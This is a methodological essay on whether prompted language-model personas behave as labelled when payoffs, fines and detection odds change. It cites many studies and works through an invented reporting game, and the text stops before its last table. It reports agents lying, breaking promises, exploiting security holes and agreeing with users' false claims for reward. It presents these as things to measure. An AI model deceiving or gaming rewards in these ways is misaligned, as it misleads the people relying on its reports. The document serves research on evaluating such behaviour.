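# Testing whether prompted personas behave as labelled when incentives change

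## What a prompted persona is and why its label needs testing

A large language model produces text in response to text, and developers steer it with a system prompt, a block of instructions that comes before the conversation. A persona is a description in the prompt that tells the model what kind of agent to be, such as honest, risk-averse or selfish. An agent here is a model that chooses actions as well as writing sentences. Personas are convenient because one model can supply many types of agent. Researchers put the agents into a market or a game, count what each one does, and report the counts as the behaviour of "the honest agent" or "the risk-averse agent". But the label comes from the researcher's own prompt, so whether the agent behaves that way has to be tested. The result may depend on how much the agent gives up by being honest or cautious in that situation.

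*When Agents Shop for You* (2026), which studies persona agents in AI-mediated markets, draws on two earlier papers for a reasonable explanation of why a few lines of text have any effect on a model. Andreas argued in 2022 that a model trained on human writing learns to model the people who wrote it, so a prompt conditions it on one such person. Shanahan and colleagues argued in 2023 that a model in conversation role-plays an agent that the prompt specifies. Neither argument establishes whether the persona affects the model's choices as well as its voice, so a model prompted to be a miser could sound like one and still give its money away.

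### How researchers write personas

The shortest kind of persona is a trait label. Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) used "cooperative" and "selfish" in *FAIRGAME*, a software framework for running language models through standard games. Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026), in *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal*, wrote twenty short biographies, including one of Pedro Silva, aged 28, who is charming but always after profit. Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026), in *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, gave agents stakeholder roles in environmental policy games ("You run a major manufacturing conglomerate, balancing profits and public scrutiny") and in one variant explicitly told them to maximise the numerical payoff. A persona can also be a rule, such as "Never state anything you know to be false".

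*Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) tried three ways of describing an attitude to risk before its main experiment: statements in the style of a Big Five personality inventory, a plain label ("You are a moderately risk-tolerant person"), and sentences that pair an attitude with an intention, in the form "When a choice involves risk, you ...". It chose the third, which produced a broad spread of risk-taking. None of its eight candidate texts mentioned the task, a foraging game with predators. This matters because if a persona specifies which move to make, the experiment tests little beyond obedience, whereas with a trait label the model has to work out what the trait requires. But trait labels are more ambiguous than explicit rules. An agent that lies under a rule against false statements has plainly broken an instruction, but when a "moderately risk-tolerant" agent plays safe, the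 model and the researcher may just interpret "moderately" differently.

A persona also differs from an incentive, even when the model receives both as text. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) distinguishes them by contingency, since a persona changes the information the model has but does not depend on what happens next. For example, the prompt "You are selfish" stays the same whether or not the agent lies, while a fine applies only if the agent lies and is caught.

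Persona agents play buyers and sellers in simulated markets, and industrialists or citizens in policy games. In user simulation, which *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines, they stand in for people with specified attributes, and researchers read a change in behaviour as the effect of the attribute. Persona agents could also be used to test oversight. For example, a company that wants to know whether its monitoring software catches lies might prompt one agent to be deceptive and another to be honest, then score the software on telling them apart. If the "deceptive" agent tells the truth whenever the fine for lying is large, the software will be marked down for missing lies that the agent never told.

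### Reciting, talking and acting

A claim such as "our agent is selfish" can rest on three different observations. The model may repeat its label when asked what kind of agent it is. It may write selfish-sounding messages and reasons. Or it may act selfishly, and keep doing so when the gains, the penalties and the chance of detection change. Readers usually want to know about the third, because it helps predict what the agent will do in untested situations, but it is also the hardest to establish.

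Ren and colleagues found that a model can report its assigned preferences accurately while its choices drift, so reciting the label is weak evidence that a persona behaves as labelled. Talk in character is stronger evidence, but rewards may shift it. *MoltNet* (2026) studied 9,214 agents with usable persona descriptions on MoltBook, a social network for AI agents. After a highly upvoted post, the agents' output matched their stated personas significantly less, and the drift was stronger among agents with more karma, the platform's running score of approval. Because the study compared output before and after the post on a live platform, the passage of time may explain part of the drift.

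A model's actions can also fail to match its prompted persona. In the game that Leon and colleagues ran, two players each choose to split or steal. Both get 3 points if both split, and both get 1 if both steal. If only one steals, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing. The paper classes ten of its twenty biographies as self-interested or emotionally reactive, yet two of the four models followed a policy of always splitting in most of their sessions. The payoffs never changed, so the experiment cannot show whether a larger reward for stealing would have made the selfish personas act selfishly.

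To find that out, an experimenter has to vary both the persona and the payoffs and compare behaviour across the combinations. The foraging study did so on a small scale, with 50 agents per persona and two predators. Bolder personas foraged farther out, and every persona that left the first location went farther when the predator posed the lower threat. The two most cautious personas never left it under either predator. Two threat levels are too few to tell whether those agents were extremely cautious or ignored the threat.

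*FAIRGAME* also varied both the persona and the payoffs, using the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. With models from early 2025, Buscemi and colleagues found more betrayal on average when they made the payoffs harsh, and more cooperation when they made them mild. That average combines the cooperative and selfish agents, so it doesn't show how the "selfish" agents alone respond to payoffs.

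Even good evidence of this sort supports only a claim about behaviour. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), language models played an idealised race to develop AI in which one available action was unsafe. Moving the persona from the lowest to the highest of six risk levels raised unsafe play by 50.5 to 98.3 percentage points, depending on the model. Among 341 human players, risk preference, measured by a paid test before the race, had almost no correlation with unsafe play (−0.015). The paper seems right to interpret a risk persona as a strong instruction about what to do, and not as evidence that the model has a stable risk preference.

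### A reporting game

In a small game invented for illustration, an agent knows that a product is defective and has to file a report on it. A true report has a payoff of 0. A false report, which calls the product sound, has a payoff of G if the lie goes undetected and −F if it is detected. The probability of detection is p.

G is the gain from lying, such as the profit on the sale. Because the payoff for a true report is 0, G is also what an agent gives up by being honest when its lie would have gone undetected. F is the fine. A detected liar does not keep the gain, so its payoff is −F. The probability of detection, p, ranges from 0, when nobody ever checks, to 1, when every lie is detected. The agent sees all three numbers before it reports. They are the game's incentive factors, the quantities that change an action's payoff.

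A plain payoff maximiser cares only about its average payoff, so it lies when the average payoff of a lie, (1 − p)G − pF, is above zero. An honest agent tells the truth whatever that payoff is. The table compares the two agents for G = 100 and F = 500.

| Detection probability | Average payoff of a false report | Payoff maximiser | Honest agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.9 | 10 − 450 = −440 | True report | True report |
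| p = 0.05 | 95 − 25 = +70 | False report | True report |

Suppose a researcher prompts a model to be honest, tests it only at p = 0.9, and gets a hundred true reports out of a hundred. A model that ignored the word "honest" and only tried to maximise its points would have produced the same result. To tell the two apart, the researcher needs a discriminating condition, a setting in which two personas, or a persona and a payoff maximiser, should act differently. Here, p = 0.05 is such a setting.

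A condition is one complete setting of all the incentive factors, such as G = 100, F = 500 and p = 0.9. A run is one execution of one persona in one condition. Models usually choose their words with some randomness, so a single run is weak evidence of how a persona behaves. Manoranjan and Gaikwad repeated each configuration five times, and the *FAIRGAME* experiments repeated each game ten times. A canonical case is a condition the experimenter chooses by hand because theory gives a clear prediction for it. With p = 0 and a large G, for example, lying is profitable and never penalised, so a payoff maximiser lies but an honest agent does not. A dense grid combines many levels of every factor. Ten levels each of G, F and p make 1,000 conditions, or 10,000 runs per persona at ten runs per condition.

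The no-persona baseline is the same model in the same condition with the persona text removed. Without it, even a discriminating condition can mislead. If the bare model also tells the truth at p = 0.05, the honest persona may have contributed nothing. *FAIRGAME* has a setting that leaves the personality out of the prompt. Manoranjan and Gaikwad instead replaced the stakeholder description with a neutral one that told agents to choose based on the payoff information. Their comparison is informative, but it tests a persona against an instruction to follow payoffs, not against the absence of a persona.

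Their policy games show how testing personas under only one set of incentives can mislead. In 41 of the 53 scenarios, coordinated environmental action was a Nash equilibrium, an outcome where no player gains by changing its own action alone. In the other 12, the equilibrium was for everyone to take the polluting or cheap option. The four models, all small open ones that newer systems have since overtaken, reached equilibrium in 74.6% to 100% of runs in most conditions of the environmental scenarios. Those results alone might suggest that the persona agents were good at strategic reasoning. But in the other 12 scenarios, the same personas almost never reached equilibrium, even when they could see the full payoff table. The agents leaned towards green actions in both settings, which matched the equilibrium only in the first.

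The baseline without personas changes what can be attributed to the persona. When the agents got the neutral instruction and the payoff table, Qwen2.5-32B reached the polluting equilibrium in 90% of 60 runs and Qwen2.5-7B in 65%. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B still never reached it. The difference in the Qwen models therefore came from removing the stakeholder text or from the payoff instruction that replaced it. Llama and Mistral failed to follow the payoffs even without a persona.

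### Manipulation checks

Psychologists met this difficulty long before language models. An experimenter studying anxiety cannot set it directly. She can only do something she expects to make people anxious, and she may be wrong. Psychologists therefore use manipulation checks, which test whether a treatment changed what the experimenter meant it to change. In *Are Manipulation Checks Necessary?*, Hauser, Ellsworth and Gonzalez (2018) quote an early argument for these checks from Leon Festinger, who warned in 1953 that it is rarely safe to assume beforehand that a treatment will succeed.

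Some manipulation checks test whether participants noticed the treatment. Others test whether it produced the intended state without changing related ones, or measure an intermediate state through which the treatment might affect the outcome. In Schachter's experiments on whether anxious people seek company, an experimenter in a white coat announced a series of electric shocks, and participants filled in an anxiety scale before saying whether they would rather wait alone. In his follow-up experiments, the treatment did not raise anxiety significantly overall, which he could know only because he had measured it.

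*The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction*, a meta-analysis of experiments on moral judgement, gives the main reason to test a persona's label. When a treatment seems to do nothing, either the state it was meant to produce does not affect the outcome or the treatment never produced that state. Likewise, if a "risk-averse" agent files the same reports as the no-persona baseline, risk aversion may not affect reporting in those conditions, or the prompt may have failed to make the agent risk-averse.

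Psychologists often don't test whether their experimental manipulations work as intended. Chester and Lasko (2020), in *Construct Validation of Experimental Manipulations in Social Psychology*, coded 348 manipulations from one year of a leading journal and found that roughly two fifths relied on face validity alone, meaning that they looked as though they should work. Most of the checks that experimenters did run were single self-report questions. *An untested foundation?*, an article from Chester and Lasko's university, VCU, gives the example of insulting feedback, which the experimenter should show makes people angry but not sad. Chester adds that the validity of a manipulation without evidence is unknown, which doesn't mean that the manipulation is invalid. Likewise, a persona label that nobody has tested may or may not be accurate.

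A poorly chosen check can pass even when the treatment fails. *What do we manipulate when reminding people of (not) having control?* points out that a check may show only that participants correctly recalled an event involving some state, not that they were in that state, as the experiment required. Asking a model to restate its persona has the same weakness.

Checks can also change what they measure. Hauser and colleagues cite research in which the ease of remembering something affected later judgements only if participants had first rated that ease, so the rating had become part of the treatment. They recommend using behavioural measures and separate pilot studies instead of asking questions in the middle of an experiment. A pilot is easy with a language model because the experimenter can ask the question in a fresh run and leave it out of the main experiment.

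*Making inferential leaps* (2022) is more sceptical of manipulation checks, which it treats as a "Band-Aid". It asks experimenters to assess, among other things, how specific a manipulation is. Specificity looks like a serious concern for personas. When Ren and colleagues changed only a persona's stated attitude, unrelated everyday choices also changed in all thirteen models they tested. For instance, a new attitude to risk could change the colour of phone case the model picked. An "honest" persona might similarly make an agent more cautious, and a cautious agent tells the truth in the reporting game whenever detection is likely, even if it is not honest.

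## Stating what each persona should do

Before any run, the researcher has to turn each persona's label into a written rule that names an action for every condition. A label such as "risk-aware" can't fail a test on its own, because the researcher could call a lie a calculated risk and a true report caution. In the reporting game, the rule must specify either a true or a false report for every combination of G, F and p.

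### The break-even probability

The expected advantage of lying, (1 − p)G − pF, equals zero when G = p(G + F), which gives a break-even detection probability of

p* = G / (G + F).

A payoff maximiser lies when p is below p* and tells the truth when p is above it. With G = 10 and F = 30, p* is 10/40, or 0.25. At p = 0.2, a lie gains 8 − 6 = 2 points on average, and at p = 0.3 it loses 9 − 7 = 2 points. At exactly 0.25, lying and telling the truth have the same expected payoff, so the researcher should either set a tie-break rule in advance or leave that condition out.

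Only the ratio of the fine to the gain affects the break-even point. If G rises to 1,000 and F to 3,000, p* is still 0.25, and an agent that follows expected value should behave as it did before. This prediction is worth testing, although an agent that ignores the payoffs would also pass.

### Labels with more than one reading

"Honest" is the easy case, since it predicts a true report in every condition.

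"Deceptive" can mean at least two things. A compulsive deceiver lies in every condition, even at p = 0.9, where it loses 26 points on average by lying. An opportunistic deceiver lies only when lying gains it points on average, which here is when p is below 0.25. The difference can affect results. In the bidding scenarios of *Evolving Deception* (2026), explicit permission to deceive raised GPT-5's "deception density", a measure of how heavily it lied, from 0.64 to 0.78 without improving its win rate. A group of higher-performing models lied less when the prompt did not mention deception, and won more often (0.80 against 0.66). Lying more and lying when it helps therefore seem to be different behaviours, and a researcher who wants one of them should specify which.

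Some experiments use a weaker treatment that only permits the agent to lie. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), agents in a sustainability game declared their next move and then acted. Their declarations were dishonest 44% of the time when the rules did not permit lying, and 65% when they did. The permission had an effect, but it can't serve as a persona's rule, because an agent that may lie can do anything without contradicting its label.

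"Risk-aware" is just as ambiguous. It could mean that the agent weighs gains and losses by their probabilities and follows the expected value, in which case it lies below 0.25. Or it could mean that losses count for more than gains of the same size. If each point lost counts as much as w points gained, the agent lies when (1 − p)G − wpF is above zero, and the threshold becomes

p* = G / (G + wF).

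With a loss weight of 2, the threshold falls to 10/70, or about 0.14. At p = 0.2, the expected-value agent still sees an advantage of 2 points and lies. The loss-weighted agent computes 8 − 12 = −4 and tells the truth. (The weight of 2 is only for illustration, and researchers can instead fit an agent's attitude to risk from its choices.)

A loss-weighted rule should also state the starting point from which the agent counts losses. Suppose the researcher adds 30 points to every outcome, so that a true report earns 30, an undetected lie earns 40 and a detected lie earns 0. The expected advantage of lying has not changed, but the agent's threshold now depends on its starting point. An agent that counts from 30 treats a detected lie as a loss of 30 points and has a threshold of 0.14, while one that counts from 0 treats it as no gain and has a threshold of 0.25.

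### Which conditions separate which personas

The table gives the predictions of all five rules for G = 10 and F = 30.

| Detection probability | Honest | Compulsive deceiver | Opportunistic deceiver | Risk-aware, expected value | Risk-aware, loss weight 2 | Discriminates between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | True | False | False | False | False | Honest and all the others |
| 0.2 | True | False | False | False | True | Honest or loss-weighted, and the other three |
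| 0.5 | True | False | True | True | True | Compulsive deceiver and all the others |

Each rule can be summarised by the detection probability p at which the agent stops lying. This threshold is 0.14 for the loss-weighted agent and 0.25 for the expected-value agent, while the honest agent never lies and the compulsive deceiver lies at every p. A condition can separate two personas only if its p lies between their thresholds. A researcher who tested only p = 0, 0.5 and 1 would therefore see the same behaviour from both risk-aware agents, however many runs she made. Lowering the fine can widen the gap. With G and F both at 10, the thresholds are 0.33 and 0.5.

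The opportunistic deceiver and the expected-value agent have identical columns because both are defined to lie exactly when (1 − p)G − pF is above zero. A plain payoff maximiser follows the same rule, so no set of conditions could separate the three. If a researcher reports that her "deceptive" agents lied more than her "risk-aware" ones, she has found a difference between two prompts, but at least one of them failed to produce the behaviour she predicted.

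The researcher can solve this by defining the labels more precisely. For example, she could decide that a deceptive agent values deceiving people for its own sake, and treat each lie as worth an extra 5 points to it. Its threshold then rises to 15/40, or 0.375, so at p = 0.3 it should lie while the expected-value agent tells the truth. Alternatively, she could add a truthful option worth as many points as the lie. An expected-value agent has no reason to prefer either, but an agent that is deceptive in the ordinary sense should still choose the lie.

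The prompt does not need to include this arithmetic, and including it would mostly test whether the model follows instructions. But a model given only a label may interpret it differently from the researcher, so it seems best to write down each plausible interpretation as a separate rule before the test, then report which rules the behaviour matched.

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, used discriminating conditions to build training data. They fine-tuned two versions of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on examples of the behaviour they wanted. The rational agent was meant to maximise its own payoff. The moral agent was meant to weigh its own payoff equally with the payoff it would get if the other player adopted the same strategy. Each agent was trained on 400 versions of a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the second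 player sees the first player's move. For 320 of these, the researchers used only payoffs for which the intended agent's best strategy differed from that of every other type they considered, such as an altruist or someone who dislikes inequality.

One of their later tests had no such filter. It asked whether a self-driving car should swerve, killing its passenger, to save ten pedestrians. The rational agent, the moral agent and the original GPT-4o all judged swerving to be the moral choice in all 200 sessions. Lu and colleagues accept that this result can't show whether the two trained agents had acquired different preferences.

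### Counting the opportunities to deviate

How often an agent lies or breaks promises also depends on how often the experiment gives it a reason to. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, worked this out in advance for six standard games and nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since succeeded. The agents had no personas and played in groups of three to five. In each scenario, the prompt gave the agent its own public announcement and those of the others, and the agent then privately chose an action. The researchers took the most common of five answers as the agent's decision and counted any departure from its announcement as a lie.

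Because the payoffs are fixed, a program can list every distinct combination of announcements and calculate what each possible departure would do, before any model has played. Shi and colleagues sort departures by who benefits if everyone else keeps their word:

- A win-win departure raises the agent's own payoff and does not harm the group.
- A selfish departure raises the agent's payoff and harms the group.
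- An altruistic departure helps the group and brings the agent no gain.
- A sabotaging departure helps neither.

In one of their examples, three fishermen share a lake that collapses if they catch more than nine fish in total, leaving everyone with nothing. The agent has announced a catch of 2 and the others 4 each, so keeping the promise makes the total 10 and destroys the lake. Catching 1 instead saves the lake and earns the agent 1, which is a win-win departure from the promise. Catching 0 also saves the lake but earns the agent nothing, which is an altruistic departure. No selfish departure exists in this scenario, so a model that makes none has not shown restraint.

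Catching 3, 4 or 5 fish makes no difference, because the lake collapses anyway. These catches would count as sabotaging under the paper's formal definition, but its worked example doesn't count them. Studies also differ on how to treat small departures from a promise. Under the rule of Shi and colleagues, an agent that promises 5 fish and catches 4 has lied. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), which studies contributions to a common pool, flags a broken promise only when the gap exceeds 5 tokens or 25% of the stated amount. An agent that promises 15 tokens and gives 11 exceeds the percentage limit but not the token limit. Either standard is defensible, but a researcher who chooses one after seeing the data can change the result.

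The opportunity base rate for a type of departure is the share of announcement combinations that allow at least one departure of that type, and it depends only on the game. In the public goods game, where players contribute to a pool that is multiplied and shared, every profitable departure harms the group and is selfish in that sense. In the El Farol Bar game, where going out is enjoyable only if fewer than half the players go, no departure is selfish in that sense. Differences in raw rates of selfish lying between these games would therefore mostly reflect the games rather than the personas.

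Shi and colleagues therefore calculate how often a model's departure was of each type in the scenarios where that type was possible. The averages were 72.9% for win-win departures, 38.4% for selfish, 27.7% for altruistic and 19.3% for sabotaging. This suggests the models were more willing to break a promise when nobody else suffered. But the win-win and selfish opportunities mostly came from different games, so some of the gap may reflect other differences between the games, such as how easy the best move is to find.

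In the paper, models broke their promises in 56.6% of scenarios, with individual models ranging from 29.4% to 68.2%. But the researchers, not the models, chose the promises. The prompt also told the agent to maximise its final payout, and breaking a promise carried no penalty. Most models usually showed little awareness in their written reasoning that they were breaking a promise.

The models can be compared with a simple payoff maximiser that believes the other players' announcements. In the public goods game, contributing nothing always pays best, so this agent would break every assigned promise except a promise to contribute nothing. It would therefore break five promises in six, or 83%, the same rate as GPT-5-mini. In the three games with only two actions, one action always pays more, so the agent would break exactly half its promises. Across all six games, it would break about 63%. (One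 of the paper's tables lists 1,347 scenarios per model and another lists 756. The 63% uses the smaller count, which fits the published rates better.) The models broke 56.6%, slightly fewer than an agent that did exactly what the prompt asked. This is good evidence that an assigned promise does little to restrain these models when the prompt tells them to maximise payoffs, but weak evidence that they are inclined to deceive.

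Shi and colleagues argue that models that break promises assigned to them would probably also break promises they write themselves. This is plausible but untested, and it may not hold, because a model that writes its own announcement could announce what it is going to do.

Sorting by opportunity also shows differences that are not visible in an overall rate. In the El Farol game with three players, GPT-5 broke half its promises, and every break was profitable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke all of its promises, and half of those breaks lost it money. In the reporting game's terms, GPT-5 acted like the opportunistic deceiver and Claude Sonnet 4.5 like the compulsive one, although each model faced only six such scenarios.

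Conditioning on opportunity shrinks the sample. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) calculates its deception rate only over eligible rounds, and the rates at which lies succeed or are caught only over eligible rounds that contain a lie. Some cells contain so few lies that the paper advises reading those rates as descriptive.

### Fidelity, sensitivity and stability

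Lu and colleagues set three requirements for a fine-tuned agent that is meant to have a particular preference. Its behaviour should be consistent with that preference (normative fidelity), adapt appropriately when payoffs change (incentive sensitivity), and hold up across prompts and domains (stability). These requirements suit prompted personas equally well.

Fidelity and sensitivity conflict if a researcher treats responsiveness as good in itself. An honest agent should file the same true report at p = 0.05 and at p = 0.9, so a score that rewards agents for responding to detection risk would penalise it for doing what its label requires. The expected-value agent should switch at p = 0.25, so the same flat behaviour would be a failure. The word "appropriately" resolves most of this conflict, provided that the researcher works out the appropriate response from the persona's rule.

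A harder conflict arises when one prompt contains two aims. If a prompt tells a sales agent to be honest and to maximise profit, the two aims require different reports whenever p is below the break-even point. No scoring method can settle which report is correct, so the researcher has to rank the aims or accept that the persona implies no prediction in those conditions.

An agent can also be sensitive to incentives without being faithful to its label. Before any fine-tuning, Lu and colleagues prompted GPT-4o to act as "a purely self-interested participant" and earn as many points as possible. When the first player has already cooperated, the second player always earns more by defecting, whatever it believes about other people. The prompted agent contradicted its label by cooperating in 98% to 100% of these decisions. As first player, it cooperated between 49% and 98% of the time depending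 on the payoffs, and tended to cooperate more when mutual cooperation earned more points. The experiment limited answers to 20 characters, which left no room for reasoning. Two OpenAI reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini, almost always defected when responding to cooperation, even without a persona, so newer systems may not fail this way.

Steady behaviour is hard to interpret on its own. In another study with self-driving cars, Lu and colleagues asked the fine-tuned agents how willing they were to buy a car that saves the most lives, even at its passengers' expense. The moral agent's willingness was 66% when its fellow passenger was a family member and 67% when it was a coworker. The rational agent's willingness rose from 20% with a family member to 87.5% with a coworker. Lu and colleagues attribute the moral agent's steadiness to its applying a consistent rule. But GPT-4o without fine-tuning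 was almost as steady, at 66% and 71%, so the training may have contributed little.

The paper interprets the rational agent's jump as self-interest responding to changed stakes. This is doubtful, because the agent was itself a passenger in both versions and its training preference counted only its own payoff. A rule written in advance would probably have predicted no difference between family and coworkers. It would also have predicted a preference for the car that protects its passengers, which the rational agent had almost no interest in buying (0% and 1.35%). Counting a family member's death as a personal loss could explain the jump, but that would mean changing the rule after seeing the result.

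Stability is about how a persona responds to changes that leave the payoffs the same. Lu and colleagues had pairs of agents set prices repeatedly in a simulated market. One prompt stressed long-run profit, and another pointed out that undercutting a rival raises sales, but costs and demand were identical. The change of wording moved the average price by 0.31 for the original GPT-4o, 0.25 for the rational agent and 0.20 for the moral agent, in a market where the competitive price was 1.47 and the monopoly price 1.93. These are large shifts, though they come from only three runs per pairing.

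In the reporting game, a researcher could test stability by turning the product report into an expense claim while keeping G, F and p the same. If an expected-value agent changes its answer, that counts against its label, whereas a change made because p has risen from 0.2 to 0.3 supports the label.

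## Choosing conditions: canonical cases and dense grids

Once each persona has a written rule, the researcher must choose the conditions for testing it. The reporting game has too many possible conditions to test them all, because G, F and p can each take any value in their ranges. She can pick a few canonical cases by hand, cross many levels of every factor in a dense grid, or use one of several designs in between. Her choice of design can affect whether a persona looks faithful.

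### What canonical cases can establish

Four canonical cases would suit the reporting game with G = 10 and F = 30. At p = 0 a lie carries no risk, and at p = 1 it always loses 30 points. The other two cases, p = 0.2 and p = 0.3, are just below and just above the break-even probability of 0.25. Neither the honest agent nor the compulsive deceiver should change its report across the four cases, while an expected-value agent should lie at 0 and 0.2 and report truthfully at 0.3 and 1.

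The main advantage of canonical cases is that failures are easy to interpret. If an "honest" agent lies at p = 0, the researcher knows which rule it broke and can read its written answers to see whether it misread the payoffs, ignored the persona or understood the label differently. With only four conditions, she can also run each one a hundred times or try the same persona on several more models.

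But canonical cases test only the conditions that researchers choose from theory. In an invented example, a researcher gives a "risk-aware" agent the expected-value rule and tests it at p = 0.1 and p = 0.9. The agent lies at 0.1 and tells the truth at 0.9, so it passes both tests. The table adds the levels in between, with 20 runs at each.

| Detection probability | Predicted report | False reports in 20 runs | Adherence rate |
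|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | False | 20 | 100% |
| 0.3 | True | 19 | 5% |
| 0.5 | True | 15 | 25% |
| 0.7 | True | 3 | 85% |
| 0.9 | True | 0 | 100% |

This agent responds to detection risk in the right direction, but it stops lying at about p = 0.6 instead of 0.25, as if the fine were about 7 points rather than 30. The two extreme cases can't reveal this, because an agent with any threshold between 0.1 and 0.9 behaves the same way in both. The four cases above would have revealed the failure at p = 0.3, but not whether the agent's real threshold was 0.35 or 0.95.

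### Sweeping one factor

The simplest remedy is to hold the other factors fixed and test many levels of one. Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) did this with the chance of detection, p, in *Epistemic Traps*. Their agent chooses between an honest report worth 10 points and a security exploit that gains 100 points if undetected and loses 100 if detected. The exploit's average payoff is 100 − 200p, so a payoff maximiser should exploit when p is below 0.45. They tested 11 levels of p from 0 to 1, with three types of agent, six models and ten random seeds. Each trial lasted 50 steps, and the deception rate is the share of the last 20 steps in which the agent chose the exploit.

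Their results depend heavily on the prompts, which specified how each agent should judge risk rather than just giving it a trait label such as "deceptive" or "cautious". The "overconfident" agent was prompted to act as a red-team hacker who puts the risk of getting caught below 10% and rarely changes this belief, even after failures. The "pessimistic" agent was a cautious security researcher who put the risk above 90% and prioritized safety. The "conflicted" agent had to estimate the risk from how often it had been caught, but keep its estimate between 10% and 60%. None of the agents saw the true p, and they could learn about it only from the outcomes of their last ten steps.

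The overconfident agents exploited almost every time, even when detection was nearly certain. The pessimistic agents almost never did, even when nobody was ever caught. Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that an agent's prior beliefs, rather than the real risk, determine whether it deceives. But an agent told to believe that the risk is under 10%, and to ignore failures, follows its instructions by exploiting at every p. The nearly constant exploitation rates therefore mostly show that the models followed the prompt, and are weak evidence of how an agent labelled only "overconfident" would respond to the same risks.

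The sweep helped most with the conflicted agent. Its deception rate fell gradually as p rose, and it often kept exploiting some of the time when p was well above 0.45. Tests at only p = 0 and p = 1 would have shown more deception at the lower risk, as they would for a payoff maximiser, and would not have revealed the lack of a sharp switch.

The paper attributes the gradual decline to the agent's wide range of permitted beliefs, but the agent's short memory could explain at least part of it. After ten exploits at a true risk of being caught of 0.4, an agent will have been caught five or more times in about 37% of histories, and will wrongly conclude that exploiting isn't worthwhile. At a true risk of 0.6, it will have been caught four times or fewer in about 17% of histories, and will wrongly continue. Even a payoff maximiser with a ten-step memory would therefore produce a gradual decline.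 Showing the agent the true p, as the reporting game does, would remove this explanation.

### Crossing several factors

Sweeping one factor can mislead if its effect depends on another factor (an interaction). In the reporting game with G = 10, raising p from 0.2 to 0.3 should stop an expected-value agent from lying when the fine is 30. When the fine is 10, the break-even point is 0.5, so the same rise in p should change nothing. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) explains that a factorial design, which crosses the levels of several factors, lets an experimenter study the factors and their interactions together. A dense grid is a factorial design with many levels.

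Xu and colleagues also ran a two-factor grid, without personas. A user made a false claim, such as that the earth is flat, and the agent either agreed or corrected the user. Each action earned a point with its own fixed probability, and the researchers crossed ten levels of each probability. An agent that knew the probabilities and maximised its expected points would correct the user whenever correction was more likely to earn a point. The agents settled reliably on correction only when it earned a point more than half the time and agreement did so less than half the time. They often got stuck on agreeing when both actions usually earned a point, and kept switching when neither did. An experimenter who varied only the probability of reward for correction, and kept the probability for agreement low, would have concluded that rewarding correction often enough makes these models honest.

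Grids can also reveal rules that nobody anticipated. In an experiment by Poncela-Casasnovas and colleagues, more than 500 people played two-player games with payoffs drawn at random from 121 settings. Mutual cooperation always paid R = 10 points and mutual defection P = 5. The researchers varied T, the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, from 5 to 15, and S, the payoff for cooperating with a defector, from 0 to 10. They then grouped people by their behaviour across the grid and found four groups with recognisable rules, plus 12% of players with no consistent rule. The table shows what each rule implies in three well-known games in the grid. In the Snowdrift game, the worst outcome is mutual defection. In the Stag Hunt, the best outcome is mutual cooperation, but a lone cooperator does worst.

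| Rule | Share of players | Prisoner's Dilemma (T > R > P > S) | Snowdrift (T > R > S > P) | Stag Hunt (R > T ≥ P > S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist: cooperate if R > T | 20% | Defect | Defect | Cooperate |
| Pessimist: cooperate if S > P | 21% | Defect | Cooperate | Defect |
| Envious: cooperate if S ≥ T | 30% | Defect | Defect | Defect |
| Trustful: always cooperate | 17% | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |

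The Prisoner's Dilemma alone can't separate the first three rules, however many times people play it. Snowdrift and the Stag Hunt together separate all four. So two canonical cases are enough for someone who already knows the candidate rules, but the researchers needed the grid to find those rules.

Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments*, gave the same 121 games to three small open models, with no personas. They then had Llama-3.1-8B play 441 games, 320 of them new, with S and T ranging from 0 to 20. The model played each game 20 times. On the original games, Llama's cooperation rates correlated with the human rates at 0.89, compared with 0.78 for the Nash equilibrium. Qwen2.5-7B followed the Nash equilibrium closely (0.93). Mistral-7B matched people less closely than Llama did, and the equilibrium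 less closely than Qwen did.

On the extended grid, Llama still cooperated mostly when S was at least as large as T, even well outside the original range. However, its choices became close to random when S and T were both near zero.

The good match on the original games is weaker evidence than it looks, because Cera Palatsi and colleagues revised their prompts repeatedly after studying the models' answers and used a second model to filter out answers with faulty logic. When they asked Llama for only a one-word choice, its cooperation looked almost random. The new games are a fairer test of whether the model predicts people's choices. The researchers preregistered a human experiment on these games, meaning that they published its design in advance, but they report no human results for them. A grid can generate predictions with little effort, but without those results we can't tell whether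 the predictions are right.

### Multiplying every payoff

Some conditions are useful because theory predicts they will make no difference. For example, multiplying every payoff in a game by ten doesn't change any player's best move, and in the reporting game it doesn't change the break-even point.

*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025) tested a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs multiplied by 0.1, 1 and 10. GPT-4o became more selfish as the payoffs shrank, Mistral Large became less selfish, and Claude 3.5 Haiku showed no consistent pattern.

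In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) followed this up with ten payoff scales, from 0.01 to 1,000. They crossed the scales with five models, five prompt languages and four persona pairings, and ran each combination ten times, for a total of 10,000 ten-round games and 200,000 decisions. Each persona was a single line, which in English told the agent that it was cooperative or selfish. All five models changed their behaviour with the scale. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed least, with cooperation rates between 37% and 45%, while Grok 4.20's rates ranged from 27% to 91%. Because the models changed in different directions, the average over all five varied by only about 15 percentage points, although three of the models each varied by more than that.

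The effect of the personas also depended on the scale. The table gives the cooperation rate under the cooperative persona minus the rate under the selfish one, in percentage points. If the personas behaved as labelled, every number would be positive.

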